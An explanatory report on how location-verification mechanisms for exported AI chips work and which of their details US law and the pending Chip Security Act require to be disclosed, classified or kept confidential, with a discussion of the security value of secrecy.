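# Public disclosure and confidentiality of security features in AI chip export controls

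## How location checks on exported AI chips work and what there is to disclose

The United States forbids the export of its most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips to China and some other countries without a government licence. Smugglers evade the rule, and legislators want exported chips to have mechanisms that reveal when they have been diverted. Whoever builds such a mechanism has to decide how much to publish about it. A buyer may want to know what the added software does before running it, and a smuggler may want the same information. How much to publish depends a good deal on how the checks work and what there is to disclose.

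### What the controls cover

The chips are mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), which perform many calculations at once. Data centres use thousands of them to train and run AI models. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the export rules for these and other "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. BIS keeps a Commerce Control List of goods and an Entity List of foreign firms and people to whom exports need a licence, as the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) explains.

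Export controls on AI chips date from 2022. Nvidia, the leading American designer, responded with slightly weaker models for the Chinese market, and in 2023 BIS changed its thresholds to cover those too. Policy has since both tightened and loosened. In January 2026 BIS stopped presuming it would refuse licences for certain chips bound for China and began judging applications case by case, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026). American chipmakers have won approval to sell about 880,000 of these less advanced chips to Chinese buyers, according to The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* (2026), but the most advanced chips remain off limits.

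Under a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The threshold is the computing power of about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, on the ground that these countries present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Diversion means moving an exported chip to an unauthorised place or user.

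A location check can therefore enforce only part of the law. It can reveal that a chip has moved to Shenzhen, but not that a Chinese company is renting chips in Johor, Malaysia. Chinese technology firms lease roughly 65 percent of data centre capacity in Johor, according to The Korea Times.

### How chips go astray

American companies design the chips but factories abroad make them, so US law enforcement has few chances to intercept a shipment. In *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), Jacob Feldgoise of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, describes a chain from designer to server manufacturer to distributor to reseller to end user, with an opportunity for smuggling at each sale. The law is weakest toward the end of that chain. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) points out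 that Nvidia and the server builders are not responsible for what a reseller does unless they have "knowledge" that it intends to divert the chips. The foreign reseller is liable, but proving a case against it may require company records that BIS cannot get without another government's help.

Erich Grunewald told Transformer that a distributor or shell company in a third country usually imports the chips legally, relabels them, ships them to China and then disappears (*Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*). El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026) reports that on 1 October 2026 US authorities arrested a man they accuse of sending servers worth more than $300 million to China with papers that gave Malaysia and Singapore as the destinations.

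Nobody knows how many advanced chips have been smuggled into China. Tavenner cites an estimate of more than 450,000 in 2024 and 2025. The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* (2026) reports that an Nvidia spokesperson put the diversion found in recent court cases at "less than one half of one percent". The two figures do not really conflict, because Nvidia's covers only what prosecutors have uncovered, while the estimate is meant to include the smuggling they have missed, the amount of which is uncertain.

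To find diversion, BIS relies on trade and licensing data, intelligence, industry tips, companies' reports of their own violations and visits to customers abroad. None of this information comes from the chips, which send nothing back after the sale. BIS therefore has no reliable way to know where chips end up after the first export, according to Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) argues more generally that the controls assume an ability to detect diversion through third countries but do not provide it.

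An internet address is weak evidence of where a machine is. In October 2026 the security firm Lava found 32 of Nvidia's B300 chips, which need a licence for export to China, behind internet addresses that appeared to be Chinese. Lava cautioned that traffic can pass through China while the hardware is elsewhere.

### Timing a chip's reply

GPS is poorly suited to checking a chip's location because its signals do not reliably penetrate data centres and are easy to fake. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), cites researchers who faked GPS signals for about $200. The study favours a method based on the speed of light.

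1. A landmark server, which is a trusted computer at a known place, sends the chip a fresh random number (the challenge) and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends the signature back. A cryptographic proof of this sort, by which a chip establishes its identity or state, is an attestation.
3. The server stops the clock and checks the signature against the public key that matches the chip's secret one. Because the number was new, an old recorded reply will not pass.
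4. The server converts the elapsed time into a maximum distance.

The conversion is one line:

d ≤ c × RTT / 2

Here d is the distance from the server to whatever answered, RTT is the round-trip time, and c is the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond. We divide by two because the signal travels out and back. If the reply arrives after 5 milliseconds, whatever answered is at most 300 × 5 / 2 = 750 km from the server. Signals in optical fibre travel at only about 200 km per millisecond, and using that speed instead of c reduces the limit to 500 km.

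The 500 km figure holds only if the signal travelled through fibre, and a radio or satellite link can be faster. The 750 km figure is more secure because no signal travels faster than light, whatever equipment the chip's owner has. The owner can delay the reply by holding it back or sending it by a longer route, but this only widens the circle and makes it harder to show that the chip is where it should be. A reply that takes 9 milliseconds, for example, gives a bound of 1,350 km. IAPS therefore suggests a hard time limit for replies, beyond which the verifier cannot rule out a forbidden location.

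A chip's owner cannot reduce the delay below the minimum set by physics. Ordinary internet traffic takes much longer than that minimum because of congestion and indirect routes, and an owner with a private line can remove some of the excess. The owner could therefore deceive a system that estimates distance from typical internet speeds, but could not defeat the 750 km bound in this way.

The safer bound makes it harder for honest owners to prove where their chips are. IAPS gives the average network round trip between Seoul and Shanghai as about 356 milliseconds, slightly more than between Seoul and Bratislava, which is some nine times as far away. At 356 milliseconds, the formula gives a radius of 53,400 km, more than the circumference of the Earth, so the reply rules out no location. After some experiments with real network times, IAPS thought that chips close to a landmark might fail to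 prove it in more than half of cases. Landmarks therefore have to be near the data centres they serve, and the time limit becomes tight near a border. Qingdao in China is about 600 km from Seoul, so a server in Seoul would need a reply in under 4 milliseconds to establish that a chip is not in Qingdao.

The checks described so far establish only the location of the device that answered. To tie the answer to a particular chip, the verifier needs the secret key to exist only in that chip. A decoy computer beside the landmark cannot sign the challenge without the key, so it would have to forward the challenge to the real chip, and the verifier would notice the delay. But if somebody copies the key out of the chip, the decoy can answer at once while the chip runs in another country, and the timing will not reveal the substitution. Tee and Happel (2026) take this risk seriously in *GPU Fingerprinting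 for Location Verification* because Nvidia did not design its key protections to resist advanced physical attacks.

They propose to identify each chip by tiny manufacturing differences instead. In a test on 24 Nvidia H200 chips, their program picked out the right one 98.8 percent of the time, and every time when it could use the better of two runs. But a run took about 2.9 seconds, and a one percent variation in that time is 29 milliseconds, enough to hide a move of over 4,000 km. The method is promising for recognising chips but still some way from being able to locate them.

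Timing checks also work only after someone installs the chip and connects it to a network, so they cannot detect a diversion while the chip is on its way to its first data centre. Officials might notice if a chip never reports at all. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the chip software would cost under $1 million and the servers between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year. Nvidia already has an optional tool, Fleet Intelligence, that estimates location from communication delays to Nvidia's own servers. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* described this feature before its release.

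### Inspections and sworn statements

The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in 2025, would require some means of detecting diversion. According to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026), it would accept site inspections or sworn company statements as alternatives to timing checks. (These statements are also called attestations, though they involve no cryptography.) A sworn statement costs little and exposes a liar to punishment, but a company that has lost or sold its chips can still sign one.

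Inspectors visit the data centre and compare serial numbers with their records. This is better evidence, though a determined smuggler can fake it. Avellar and Grunewald describe the 2026 indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro, who allegedly replaced diverted servers with non-working replicas bearing the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers. Prosecutors allege that one of the men posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that inspectors test whether the equipment works, and add that a cryptographic attestation from a powered-on chip would be stronger confirmation than a sticker.

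CSET's researchers judged five families of methods by whether they were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and only physical inspections and timing checks passed. They then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and Feldgoise told Tavenner that inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than timing checks in any of them. This result comes from a model and concerns cost, and CSET still wants inspections as a supplement, especially to follow up a suspicious reading.

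### Seven things one could publish

Each of these checks involves several kinds of information, so a call to publish "the mechanism" or keep it secret could refer to any of them.

- That the mechanism exists: Reuters revealed in 2025 that US authorities had hidden trackers in some chip shipments, as Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) relates, and a smuggler who knows this still does not know which crate holds one.
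- Its design: IAPS printed the formula and the outline of the protocol for anyone to read, and a company could build on both without releasing its code or its list of servers.
- Its source code: Tee and Happel put their fingerprinting program online while suggesting that verifiers hold other such programs in reserve, unseen.
- Its settings, such as time thresholds, server sites and the inspection schedule: BIS could announce that it inspects at random without posting the dates, or state a time limit without saying where every server stands.
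- Its keys: the verifier can publish the public key that checks a chip's signature, and the secret key that makes the signature never has to leave the chip.
- Its known weaknesses: when Lava reported a flaw in an Nvidia monitoring tool in October 2026, operators needed to know the severity and the version that fixed it, and nobody had to release a key or a customer's records.
- The data it collects: exporters file shipment details under public rules, yet, as Avellar and Grunewald note, the government keeps the filings themselves from the public for commercial and security reasons.

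The separation between design, source code and settings is not perfect. A competent reader can work out the design from the source code, but not the reverse. Whatever BIS decides, the chip's owner will also learn some settings through use, because they can see the network address each challenge comes from.

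## What the law keeps secret and what a classified annex holds

BIS must withhold some information, may withhold more if it has a legal ground, and must release the rest to anyone who asks. These rules come from the export control statute, the general law on government records and a presidential order on classified information. They overlap, and a single file can contain both a company's trade secret and a classified intelligence finding.

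### Information that companies give to BIS

US dual-use export controls rest on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). Section 1761(h) (50 U.S.C. § 4820(h)) requires BIS to withhold from the public any information it obtains in connection with licence applications, reporting or record-keeping requirements, enforcement activities or other operations under the Act. This includes licences themselves, BIS's decisions on them and evidence from investigations. BIS can publish such information only if the Secretary of Commerce determines that its release is in the national interest.

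Much of the information involved in a location check would be confidential under this section of the law. This includes any report an exporter has to make that a chip failed to respond, and any licence condition on how often the chip must respond. The government must also keep a mechanism's design confidential once the designer has submitted it, but the section does not stop a designer such as Nvidia from publishing a design it has also sent to BIS.

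The section applies less clearly to material that BIS writes itself. The words "submitted or obtained" fit a company's filing better than a study by BIS's own engineers. But the section also covers licensing decisions, which BIS writes, so a court might read the words broadly. It is therefore uncertain whether the section would cover an internal estimate of how easily a smuggler could fool a timing check.

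Congress has much better access to this information than the public. Section 1761(h) does not authorise BIS to withhold anything from Congress or its auditor, the Government Accountability Office. Either the chair or the ranking minority member of a committee with jurisdiction can obtain the information by asking for it, so the majority party cannot block a request. Members may not pass on what a company submitted in confidence unless the full committee determines that withholding it is contrary to the national interest. Agencies that enforce the controls must share relevant information with one another, as far as the protection of intelligence and police sources allows. Chip buyers, outside researchers and foreign governments have no right of access under the section.

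### Rules made without the usual procedure

Most federal agencies have to publish a proposed rule, invite comments and respond to the important ones. Courts can strike down an arbitrary rule, and they have often required agencies to disclose the technical studies behind a proposal. Section 1762 of ECRA exempts export control work from these procedures and from the usual judicial review, with exceptions for certain penalty cases. BIS could therefore require a location mechanism without first publishing a draft or the tests behind it. The president still has to notify two congressional committees in advance of proposed changes to the export regulations and explain the reasons.

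Section 1762 does not, however, exempt BIS from the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), because the exemption covers sections 551 and 553 through 559 of the administrative code, and FOIA is section 552. FOIA gives people a right to request records and also requires agencies to publish their general rules in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. An agency generally cannot enforce an unpublished rule against someone who had no notice of it. A general requirement to fit chips with location checks would therefore have to be public. BIS could still put the detailed settings into individual licences, which section 1761(h) keeps confidential.

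### Requests for records

Under FOIA anyone may ask for an agency's records, and the agency must release them unless one of nine exemptions applies. If it can reasonably separate the exempt passages from the rest, it has to release the rest. Several of the exemptions could apply to chip security:

- Exemption 1 covers properly classified information.
- Exemption 3 covers information that another statute protects, and section 1761(h) is such a statute. The practice is older than ECRA: ProPublica's *50 USC App 2411(c)(1)* lists the section's predecessor among the laws that agencies cited when they refused requests.
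- Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information from outside the government. Since the Supreme Court decided *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* in 2019, a company has not had to show that release would substantially harm its competitive position.
- Exemption 5 covers internal drafts and advice.
- Exemption 7(E) covers law enforcement techniques and guidelines whose release could help people to evade the law. BIS might use it for an inspection schedule or an alarm threshold.

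FOIA has no general exemption for information that would be dangerous if released. The US Navy refused to release maps and data on explosives stored at a base in Washington State, citing an exemption for internal personnel rules. In *Milner v. Department of the Navy* (2011), the Supreme Court held that this exemption covers only personnel matters. The Court noted that the government had other ways to protect such information, including classification.

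Agencies mark many sensitive documents as "controlled unclassified information". Staff must store and share these with care, but BIS cannot refuse a FOIA request because of the mark alone and would still need one of the exemptions.

The U.S. Code's *Authority to withhold from public disclosure certain technical data* also lets the Defense Department withhold technical data with a military or space application if exporting the data would require a licence, even if the data is unclassified. This power might cover some tests that the department ran on chips, but it does not extend to BIS's files.

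### What the government can classify

Executive Order 13526, which President Obama issued in 2009, sets the rules for classification. An official with classification authority may classify information only if the government owns it, produced it or controls it, and only if it falls within one of the order's categories. The official must also be able to identify or describe the damage to national security that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause. The level (Confidential, Secret or Top Secret) depends on how serious that damage would be.

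Two of the categories fit chip security mechanisms well. One covers "scientific, technological, or economic matters relating to the national security". The other covers the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems, installations, infrastructure and protection services, where they relate to national security. If a government laboratory discovered how to copy the secret key from an exported chip, its finding could fall within both. Other categories cover intelligence sources and information that foreign governments supply in confidence.

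Officials cannot classify a chip company's own design merely because it could help smugglers, since the company developed it without government control. They could classify their own evaluation of the design, but the engineers best placed to fix a weakness might then need security clearances to read about it.

The order also forbids officials to classify information to hide inefficiency or error, prevent embarrassment or restrain competition. If a location check raised false alarms for half of honest owners, BIS could not classify that figure just because it looked bad. It would have to explain how disclosing the figure would damage national security.

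Officials may classify a collection of unclassified facts if together they reveal something that the individual facts do not. A complete map of the landmark servers and their time limits might show where coverage is thin, so BIS would have a better case for classifying the map than for classifying any single server's address, which a chip's owner can see anyway.

The owner of a business secret decides who may read it. Nvidia can let a customer inspect its code under a non-disclosure agreement, or publish the code at any time, but a customer cannot gain access to a classified document by signing a contract with Nvidia.

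### The classified annex

In June 2026 Representative Bill Huizenga of Michigan, the Chip Security Act's main sponsor in the House, filed a version of the Act as *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Each report it requires on chip security mechanisms must be "in unclassified form" but "may include a classified annex". Congress often uses this wording when it asks agencies for reports on partly secret matters, and ECRA's requirement for an annual report to Congress is almost the same (50 U.S.C. § 4824).

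Under this wording, the Secretary of Commerce cannot classify the whole report, but does not have to write a classified annex or, if there is one, mention it in the unclassified part.

The amendment does not say who decides what goes into the annex, which leaves the choice to the Secretary, who submits the report. If a finding came from an intelligence agency that has classified it, the Secretary cannot simply move it into the open part. The Secretary also cannot use the annex to hide information that fails the test for classification, such as a trade secret of no importance to national security. Commerce could still give the trade secret to the committees in a separate, unclassified attachment and rely on section 1761(h) to keep it from the public.

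Reading an annex ordinarily requires a security clearance, a signed non-disclosure agreement and a need to know the contents. Members of Congress have access by virtue of their office, but their staff must go through the clearance process. Under the June amendment, the reports go to the Senate Banking Committee and the House committees on Foreign Affairs and on Energy and Commerce. A buyer in Malaysia or a university researcher without a clearance could not read the annex.

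The public might not see the unclassified part either. The amendment requires the Secretary to send the report to the committees but does not require publication. A committee could publish it, or someone could request a copy from BIS under FOIA, though BIS could redact whatever the exemptions allow.

Other proposals would require publication. The House bill H.R. 5287 would have the Defense Department report each year on China's chip manufacturing. According to Congress Docket's *Annual report on advanced semiconductor manufacturing capabilities of China*, the department would have to include a classified annex, post the unclassified part or a synopsis on a public website, and announce it in the Federal Register. Another *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), proposed by Representative Greg Stanton of Arizona, would have the State Department report on whether chip export controls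 work. It specifies which official may add an annex and would require the department to post the unclassified report online.

| Report | Classified annex | Publication of the unclassified part |
|---|---|---|
| Chip Security Act, June 2026 amendment | Optional | Not required |
| ECRA annual report | Optional | Not required |
| Stanton amendment | Optional | Whole unclassified report on the State Department's website |
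| H.R. 5287 | Required | Unclassified part or a synopsis on a federal website |

H.R. 5287 calls for a notice in the Federal Register, but it is not the most open of these. The Defense Department could satisfy it with a short synopsis, while the State Department would have to post everything unclassified.

### The bill's progress

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the *Chip Security Act* (2025) in the U.S. Senate on 8 May 2025, and Representative Huizenga introduced a nearly identical *Chip Security Act* in the U.S. House of Representatives a week later. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a rewritten version by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimated that BIS would need the equivalent of ten more full-time employees, at a cost of $12 million through 2031.

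Supporters then tried to attach the Act and two other China-focused export control measures to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for decades. Chow (2026) reported in July that Beijing had denounced the effort (*Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The House passed its version of the defence bill that month by 219 votes to 206, while the Senate's was stuck (MeriTalk, *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*). By November the Senate's version contained the Chip Security Act, though the Trump administration had not endorsed it (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*).

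On 4 December 2026 the journalist Maggie Eastland reported that House and Senate leaders had accepted all three measures for the final defence bill. The day before, Senator Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, had given the last approval needed. Both chambers must still pass the bill, and the president must sign it.

Eastland's unnamed sources described the changes to the three measures as minimal. The negotiators have not yet released the text, so any changes to the clauses on annexes, consultation or confidentiality are unconfirmed. Whether the changes are minimal may also depend on which earlier version they are compared with. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026) quotes the March committee version, which requires mechanisms to reliably detect diversion "to the maximum extent practicable". Huizenga's June amendment instead has "to the extent consistent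 with the recommendations" in the Secretary's first report, so a cautious report could lead to a weak rule.

On 30 November, before the vote, Nvidia announced that it would require "neocloud" customers (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to adopt Fleet Intelligence, which had been optional. The resulting location data belong to private companies, and section 1761(h) does not apply to the data until BIS obtains them.

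### What the June 2026 amendment requires

The Secretary would begin assessing possible mechanisms on the day the Act became law. A report to Congress would be due within 210 days of that date, proposed regulations within 270 days and a final rule within a year. If the president signed the bill on 31 December 2026, for example, the report would be due by 29 July 2027, the proposed regulations by 27 September and the final rule by the end of that year. Legislators might have only 60 days to consider the report before the regulations were proposed.

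The June 2026 House amendment calls for "robust consultation with the public" during the first assessment, before the final rule and in later years. The Secretary must seek the views of supply-chain companies, security and privacy specialists, and academic researchers. The Secretary must also ask for comments on how companies should share information securely, and must explain how the rules would work in countries whose laws restrict the movement of data. People probably could not comment usefully on a timing check without knowing its general design, so the consultation creates some pressure to publish.

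That pressure has little legal force, because the amendment also incorporates ECRA's section 1762. The Secretary decides what form of consultation is appropriate, and the usual rules on public comment and judicial review do not apply. If Commerce published a page of vague questions and allowed a week for replies, a chip buyer might object that the consultation was not robust, but would have no ordinary way to challenge it in court.

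Incorporating section 1761(h) has a clearer effect, because it would require BIS to keep the information firms submit under the amendment from the public. The amendment would let the Secretary demand information from anyone involved in designing, making, selling or distributing an exported chip, including "essential information relating to the chip security mechanisms". The Congressional Budget Office notes that the duty to supply information would extend to firms that do not need an export licence. Without section 1761(h), a firm might worry that information gathered under the new Act did not count as information obtained under ECRA, and would have to rely on FOIA's exemption for trade secrets.

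Within two years, and then annually for three more, the Secretary would have to assess possible improvements to the mechanisms. Each assessment would have to cover their effect on chip performance, any new vulnerabilities they might introduce and their susceptibility to tampering. The Secretary would also have to estimate the cost of defeating them "at-scale", which can be far lower per chip than the cost of defeating one. If an attack needed $1 million of equipment and then $100 of work on each chip (both figures are invented), a smuggler with ten chips would pay $100,100 per chip, while a smuggler with 10,000 would pay $200. The mechanism might therefore stop small smugglers but do little to deter large ones.

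The May 2025 bills already included the estimate of circumvention costs and the optional annex, but much else has changed. Huizenga's first bill would have required location verification on exported chips within 180 days, before any report to Congress. He circulated an intermediate version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025), for the previous year's defence bill. It was visibly a draft, since the report was due a year before the deadline for the assessment it was meant to describe.

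| | May 2025 House bill | August 2025 draft | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main requirement | Location verification within 180 days | A mechanism that permits location verification, within one year | A mechanism that reliably detects diversion, within one year |
| First report due | One year | One year | 210 days |
| Public consultation | Not required | On later improvements | On the first assessment, the rule and later improvements |
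| Duty on confidentiality | "prioritize confidentiality" | Prioritise reducing confidentiality and cybersecurity risks | Prioritise reducing confidentiality and cybersecurity risk |
| ECRA sections 1761(h) and 1762 | Not imported | Not imported | Imported |

The Act now requires more public consultation and gives more protection to what companies submit. BIS may receive less information than it would have under the earlier versions. Both 2025 texts required licence holders to promptly report credible signs of diversion or tampering. Under the June amendment, the Secretary "may", but need not, require reports when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not gone to a forbidden destination.

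### Whose confidentiality the bill protects

The duty to "prioritize confidentiality" seems meant to protect the people and companies whose chips report their locations, rather than to keep the mechanisms secret. The May 2025 House bill puts the duty under the heading "Privacy", a word people wouldn't normally use for the secrecy of a timing protocol.

The later versions changed the heading to "Privacy and cybersecurity" and the duty to one of reducing "confidentiality and cybersecurity risk". In computer security, a confidentiality risk is a risk that data will reach somebody who should not have it. A location check creates such risks because it could reveal which company runs a data centre and how many chips it has, and a badly written one might expose customers' data. Elsewhere in the June amendment, the drafters ask for ways to share information about mechanisms "while protecting confidential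 intellectual property", which suggests that they would have used similar wording here if they had meant to protect technical secrets.

The broader reading is still arguable, because withholding a design might count as reducing a cybersecurity risk if publishing it would make a mechanism easier to attack. The Secretary could argue this for a particular detail, but would have to show that secrecy reduces the risk. An advocate of outside review could cite the same duty to support publication. The duty also applies only to the enhanced mechanisms that may follow the later assessments, so it would not govern the first generation of checks.

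On the best reading, therefore, the Secretary must protect users' data and the security of their machines, but has no general duty to hide the mechanism or to publish it.

### An illustrative division of the reports

The table below shows one way the Secretary could apply the classification rules to divide the required contents between open text and annex, though Commerce may well do it differently. An entry belongs in the annex only if an official has classified the information. The first five rows cover the 210-day report, and the rest cover the later assessments, whose reports must also include the first four items for any enhanced mechanisms.

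| Required item | Open text | Classified annex |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanisms the Secretary plans to propose | The types of mechanism and the chips that need them | Intelligence on smuggling routes that influenced the choice |
| Research directions and incentives | Topics, such as resistance to tampering, and any rewards for companies | An unrepaired weakness, found by a government laboratory, that prompted a topic |
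| Roadmap | All stages and dates | Nothing |
| Changes to the controls on particular countries | The proposed changes and general reasons | Information from foreign governments and secret assessments of them |
| Cost of the mechanisms | Totals and ranges for each type | Nothing |
| Effect on chip performance | Measured results | Nothing |
| New vulnerabilities | Number, severity and whether a repair exists | Technical details of unrepaired flaws that the government found |
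| Benefits for compliance and detection | Share of chips checked and number of diversions found | Cases that came from intelligence sources |
| Susceptibility to tampering | Which mechanisms the government tested and an overall rating for each | Test results that would show how to defeat a mechanism |
| Cost of circumvention at scale | A broad range per chip | The breakdown by method and equipment |

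The annex cannot hold everything that the open text leaves out, as the row on costs shows. A supplier's price for adding a secure component to a chip may be a trade secret, but releasing it would probably not damage national security, so Commerce would have to combine it with other figures in the open report or send it to the committees separately.

The first row matters most in practice. Under the June amendment, the final rule must be consistent with the Secretary's recommendations. If Commerce put a recommendation in the annex, an exporter without a clearance could not check whether the rule followed what the Secretary had told Congress. Commerce can put the supporting intelligence in the annex and keep the recommendation itself out of it.

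## The case for keeping security features confidential

When Commerce leaves something out of a public report, or Nvidia declines to explain part of a mechanism, it is usually because smugglers might use the information. Many cryptographers hold that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key, a rule called Kerckhoffs's principle. Advocates of confidentiality can accept this as advice to designers and still argue that real location checks will have flaws, and that a smuggler who has to find them unaided will need more time and money.

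### A capable enemy and hardware that is hard to repair

A small smuggler may have no technical staff, but the buyers who most want the chips can hire experts and laboratories. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues drew on a workshop of specialists in hardware security, machine learning and policy, and concluded that protections would have to withstand well-funded attackers, possibly including states. Few commercial products could resist a state forever, so the practical aim is to make the attack slow and expensive. Avellar and Grunewald accept this standard, arguing that a check smugglers can evade can still be useful if evasion raises their costs.

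Part of an attacker's work is figuring out what the defence is. Pavlovic (2011), in *Gaming security by obscurity*, points out that modern cryptographers assume attackers have limited computing power, yet still assume that someone will find any feasible attack. Pavlovic doubts the second assumption because finding an attack takes ingenuity and programming effort, and real attackers have limited amounts of both.

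Pavlovic also observes that an attacker needs only one gap to enter a system, while the defender must guard every entrance. Once the attacker is inside, the advantage shifts to the defender, who needs to find only one sign of the intrusion. A smuggler who has diverted chips is in much the same position as that intruder. The paperwork, the timing checks and the inspector's visit all have to go well, because one discrepancy may be enough to start an investigation. If BIS does not announce every sign it looks for, the smuggler cannot be sure of having hidden them all. The paper is theoretical and does not measure real attackers, so it makes the defender's advantage plausible but does not show how large it is.

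Flaws in a chip's hardware are also hard to repair. Nvidia can update a chip's software, but it cannot alter the circuits of a chip already in a data centre in Johor. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) warn that security features built into AI chips face severe problems and that insecure chips may need to be replaced. They expect that smugglers or governments will be able to get around these features until research advances a good deal. They are writing about treaties between states, where a government may be the one cheating, and they want researchers to develop open-source designs for the security components. Their warning therefore supports keeping known flaws secret more than it supports keeping designs secret.

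If Commerce published its Chip Security Act assessments of tampering and circumvention costs in full detail before the flaws they describe were fixed, it would save smugglers much of the work of finding them. Commerce also cannot withdraw a published finding that turns out to help smugglers, whereas it can release a withheld finding later if it proves harmless.

### How evaluators price secrecy

Laboratories in many countries test the security of computer products under an international standard, the Common Criteria. To compare attacks, they estimate how much effort each would take and convert the estimate into points. The testing manual, Common Criteria's *CEM:2022* (2022), lists five factors for this estimate, including how much the attacker has to know about the product.

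| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Time to find the attack and carry it out | 0 for up to a day, 1 for a week, 2 for a fortnight and 4 for a month; then 3 more for each extra month up to the fourth (13 in all) and 2 more for each of the next two (17 in all); 19 for anything longer |
| General expertise | Layman 0; proficient 3; expert 6; experts in several fields 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0; restricted 3; sensitive 7; critical 11 |
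| Window of opportunity (access to the product) | Unlimited 0; easy 1; moderate 4; difficult 10; insufficient, so that the attack fails |
| Equipment | Standard 0; specialised 4; bespoke 7; several bespoke types 9 |

Knowledge is "restricted" if the developer shares it with other organisations only under a non-disclosure agreement, "sensitive" if only particular teams inside the company have it, and "critical" if only a few individuals do. Needing critical knowledge adds more points to an attack's score than expertise, access or equipment can. The time an attack takes can add more points than critical knowledge only if it exceeds three months.

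The evaluator adds up the points and reads off the "attack potential" that the attack requires:

- 0 to 9 points: Basic
- 10 to 13: Enhanced-Basic
- 14 to 19: Moderate
- 20 to 24: High
- 25 or more: Beyond High

Suppose one expert with specialised equipment needs two months to defeat a chip's location check. The expert works for a smuggler who owns plenty of chips, and so has unlimited access to them.

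| Factor | Design is public | Design is restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Two months | 7 | 7 |
| One expert | 6 | 6 |
| Knowledge of the product | 0 | 3 |
| Unlimited access | 0 | 0 |
| Specialised equipment | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 17 (Moderate) | 20 (High) |

Secrecy about the design has moved the attack up a band, although the chip is the same in both columns.

The calculation assumes that the attacker has to obtain the restricted documents. An attacker might instead learn the same things by studying the chip, and according to the manual, one factor can often replace another. If the study took a third month, the time score would rise from 7 to 10, and the total would again be 20 with no inside knowledge. On this scale, restricting the design adds about as much to the score as one extra month of an expert's work. The equivalent is two to three extra months for sensitive knowledge and at least four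 for critical knowledge. Secrecy would add very little at any of these levels if the expert could work out the design in a week.

These equivalents are rough, and the point values behind them were not set with AI chips in mind. Common Criteria describes the values as a guide that has no mathematical proof, and it lets evaluators adjust them for different technologies.

A version for smartcards weighs secrecy differently. *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), from the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, separates the effort of finding an attack from the effort of repeating it with instructions. Slides from the industry body GlobalPlatform (2026) show that the same division and bands were still in use in May 2026.

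Under the smartcard rules, finding the attack in the example would score 13 points. Repeating it would score 9 if a proficient person with specialised equipment could do so within a day. The total of 22 would rate the product as resistant to attackers with Enhanced-Basic potential. Restricted knowledge of the design adds only 2 points, and 24 is still in the same band. The design would have to be classed as sensitive, which adds 4 points, for the product to reach Moderate. Whether secrecy changes the rating therefore depends on which table the evaluator uses and how close the attack's score is to a boundary.

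The smartcard rules are more useful for judging the harm of publishing a flaw. Of the 22 points in the example, 13 are for finding the flaw, and a person with full instructions would face only the other 9. A notice that a flaw exists, without instructions, would save an attacker less work. ENISA treats complete sharing between attackers as the worst case, because rival criminal groups that attack for profit may keep a method to themselves. Smugglers may do the same, in which case publishing the method would give every group what only one had before.

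Designers who publish a design lose the points for design knowledge but can keep others. The *Threat Model* of OpenPRoT, an open-source project for security firmware (the low-level software that controls hardware), rates knowledge of the product as public but knowledge of its signing keys as critical. An attack that needed a signing key would still score highly, but one that exploited an error in the code would score nothing for knowledge, since anyone can read the code.

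### Anti-tamper features in exported weapons

The US Defense Department has faced a similar problem for decades. When it sells a missile or a radar abroad, the equipment may be captured, or the buyer may resell it or take it apart. The department therefore adds "anti-tamper" features. Its directive *Anti-Tamper (AT)* (2015) defines these as engineering meant to "prevent or delay" the exploitation of critical technology, and covers sales between governments, commercial sales and other exports. The department's *What Is Anti-Tamper* says that proper use of these features adds "significant longevity" to the technology they protect.

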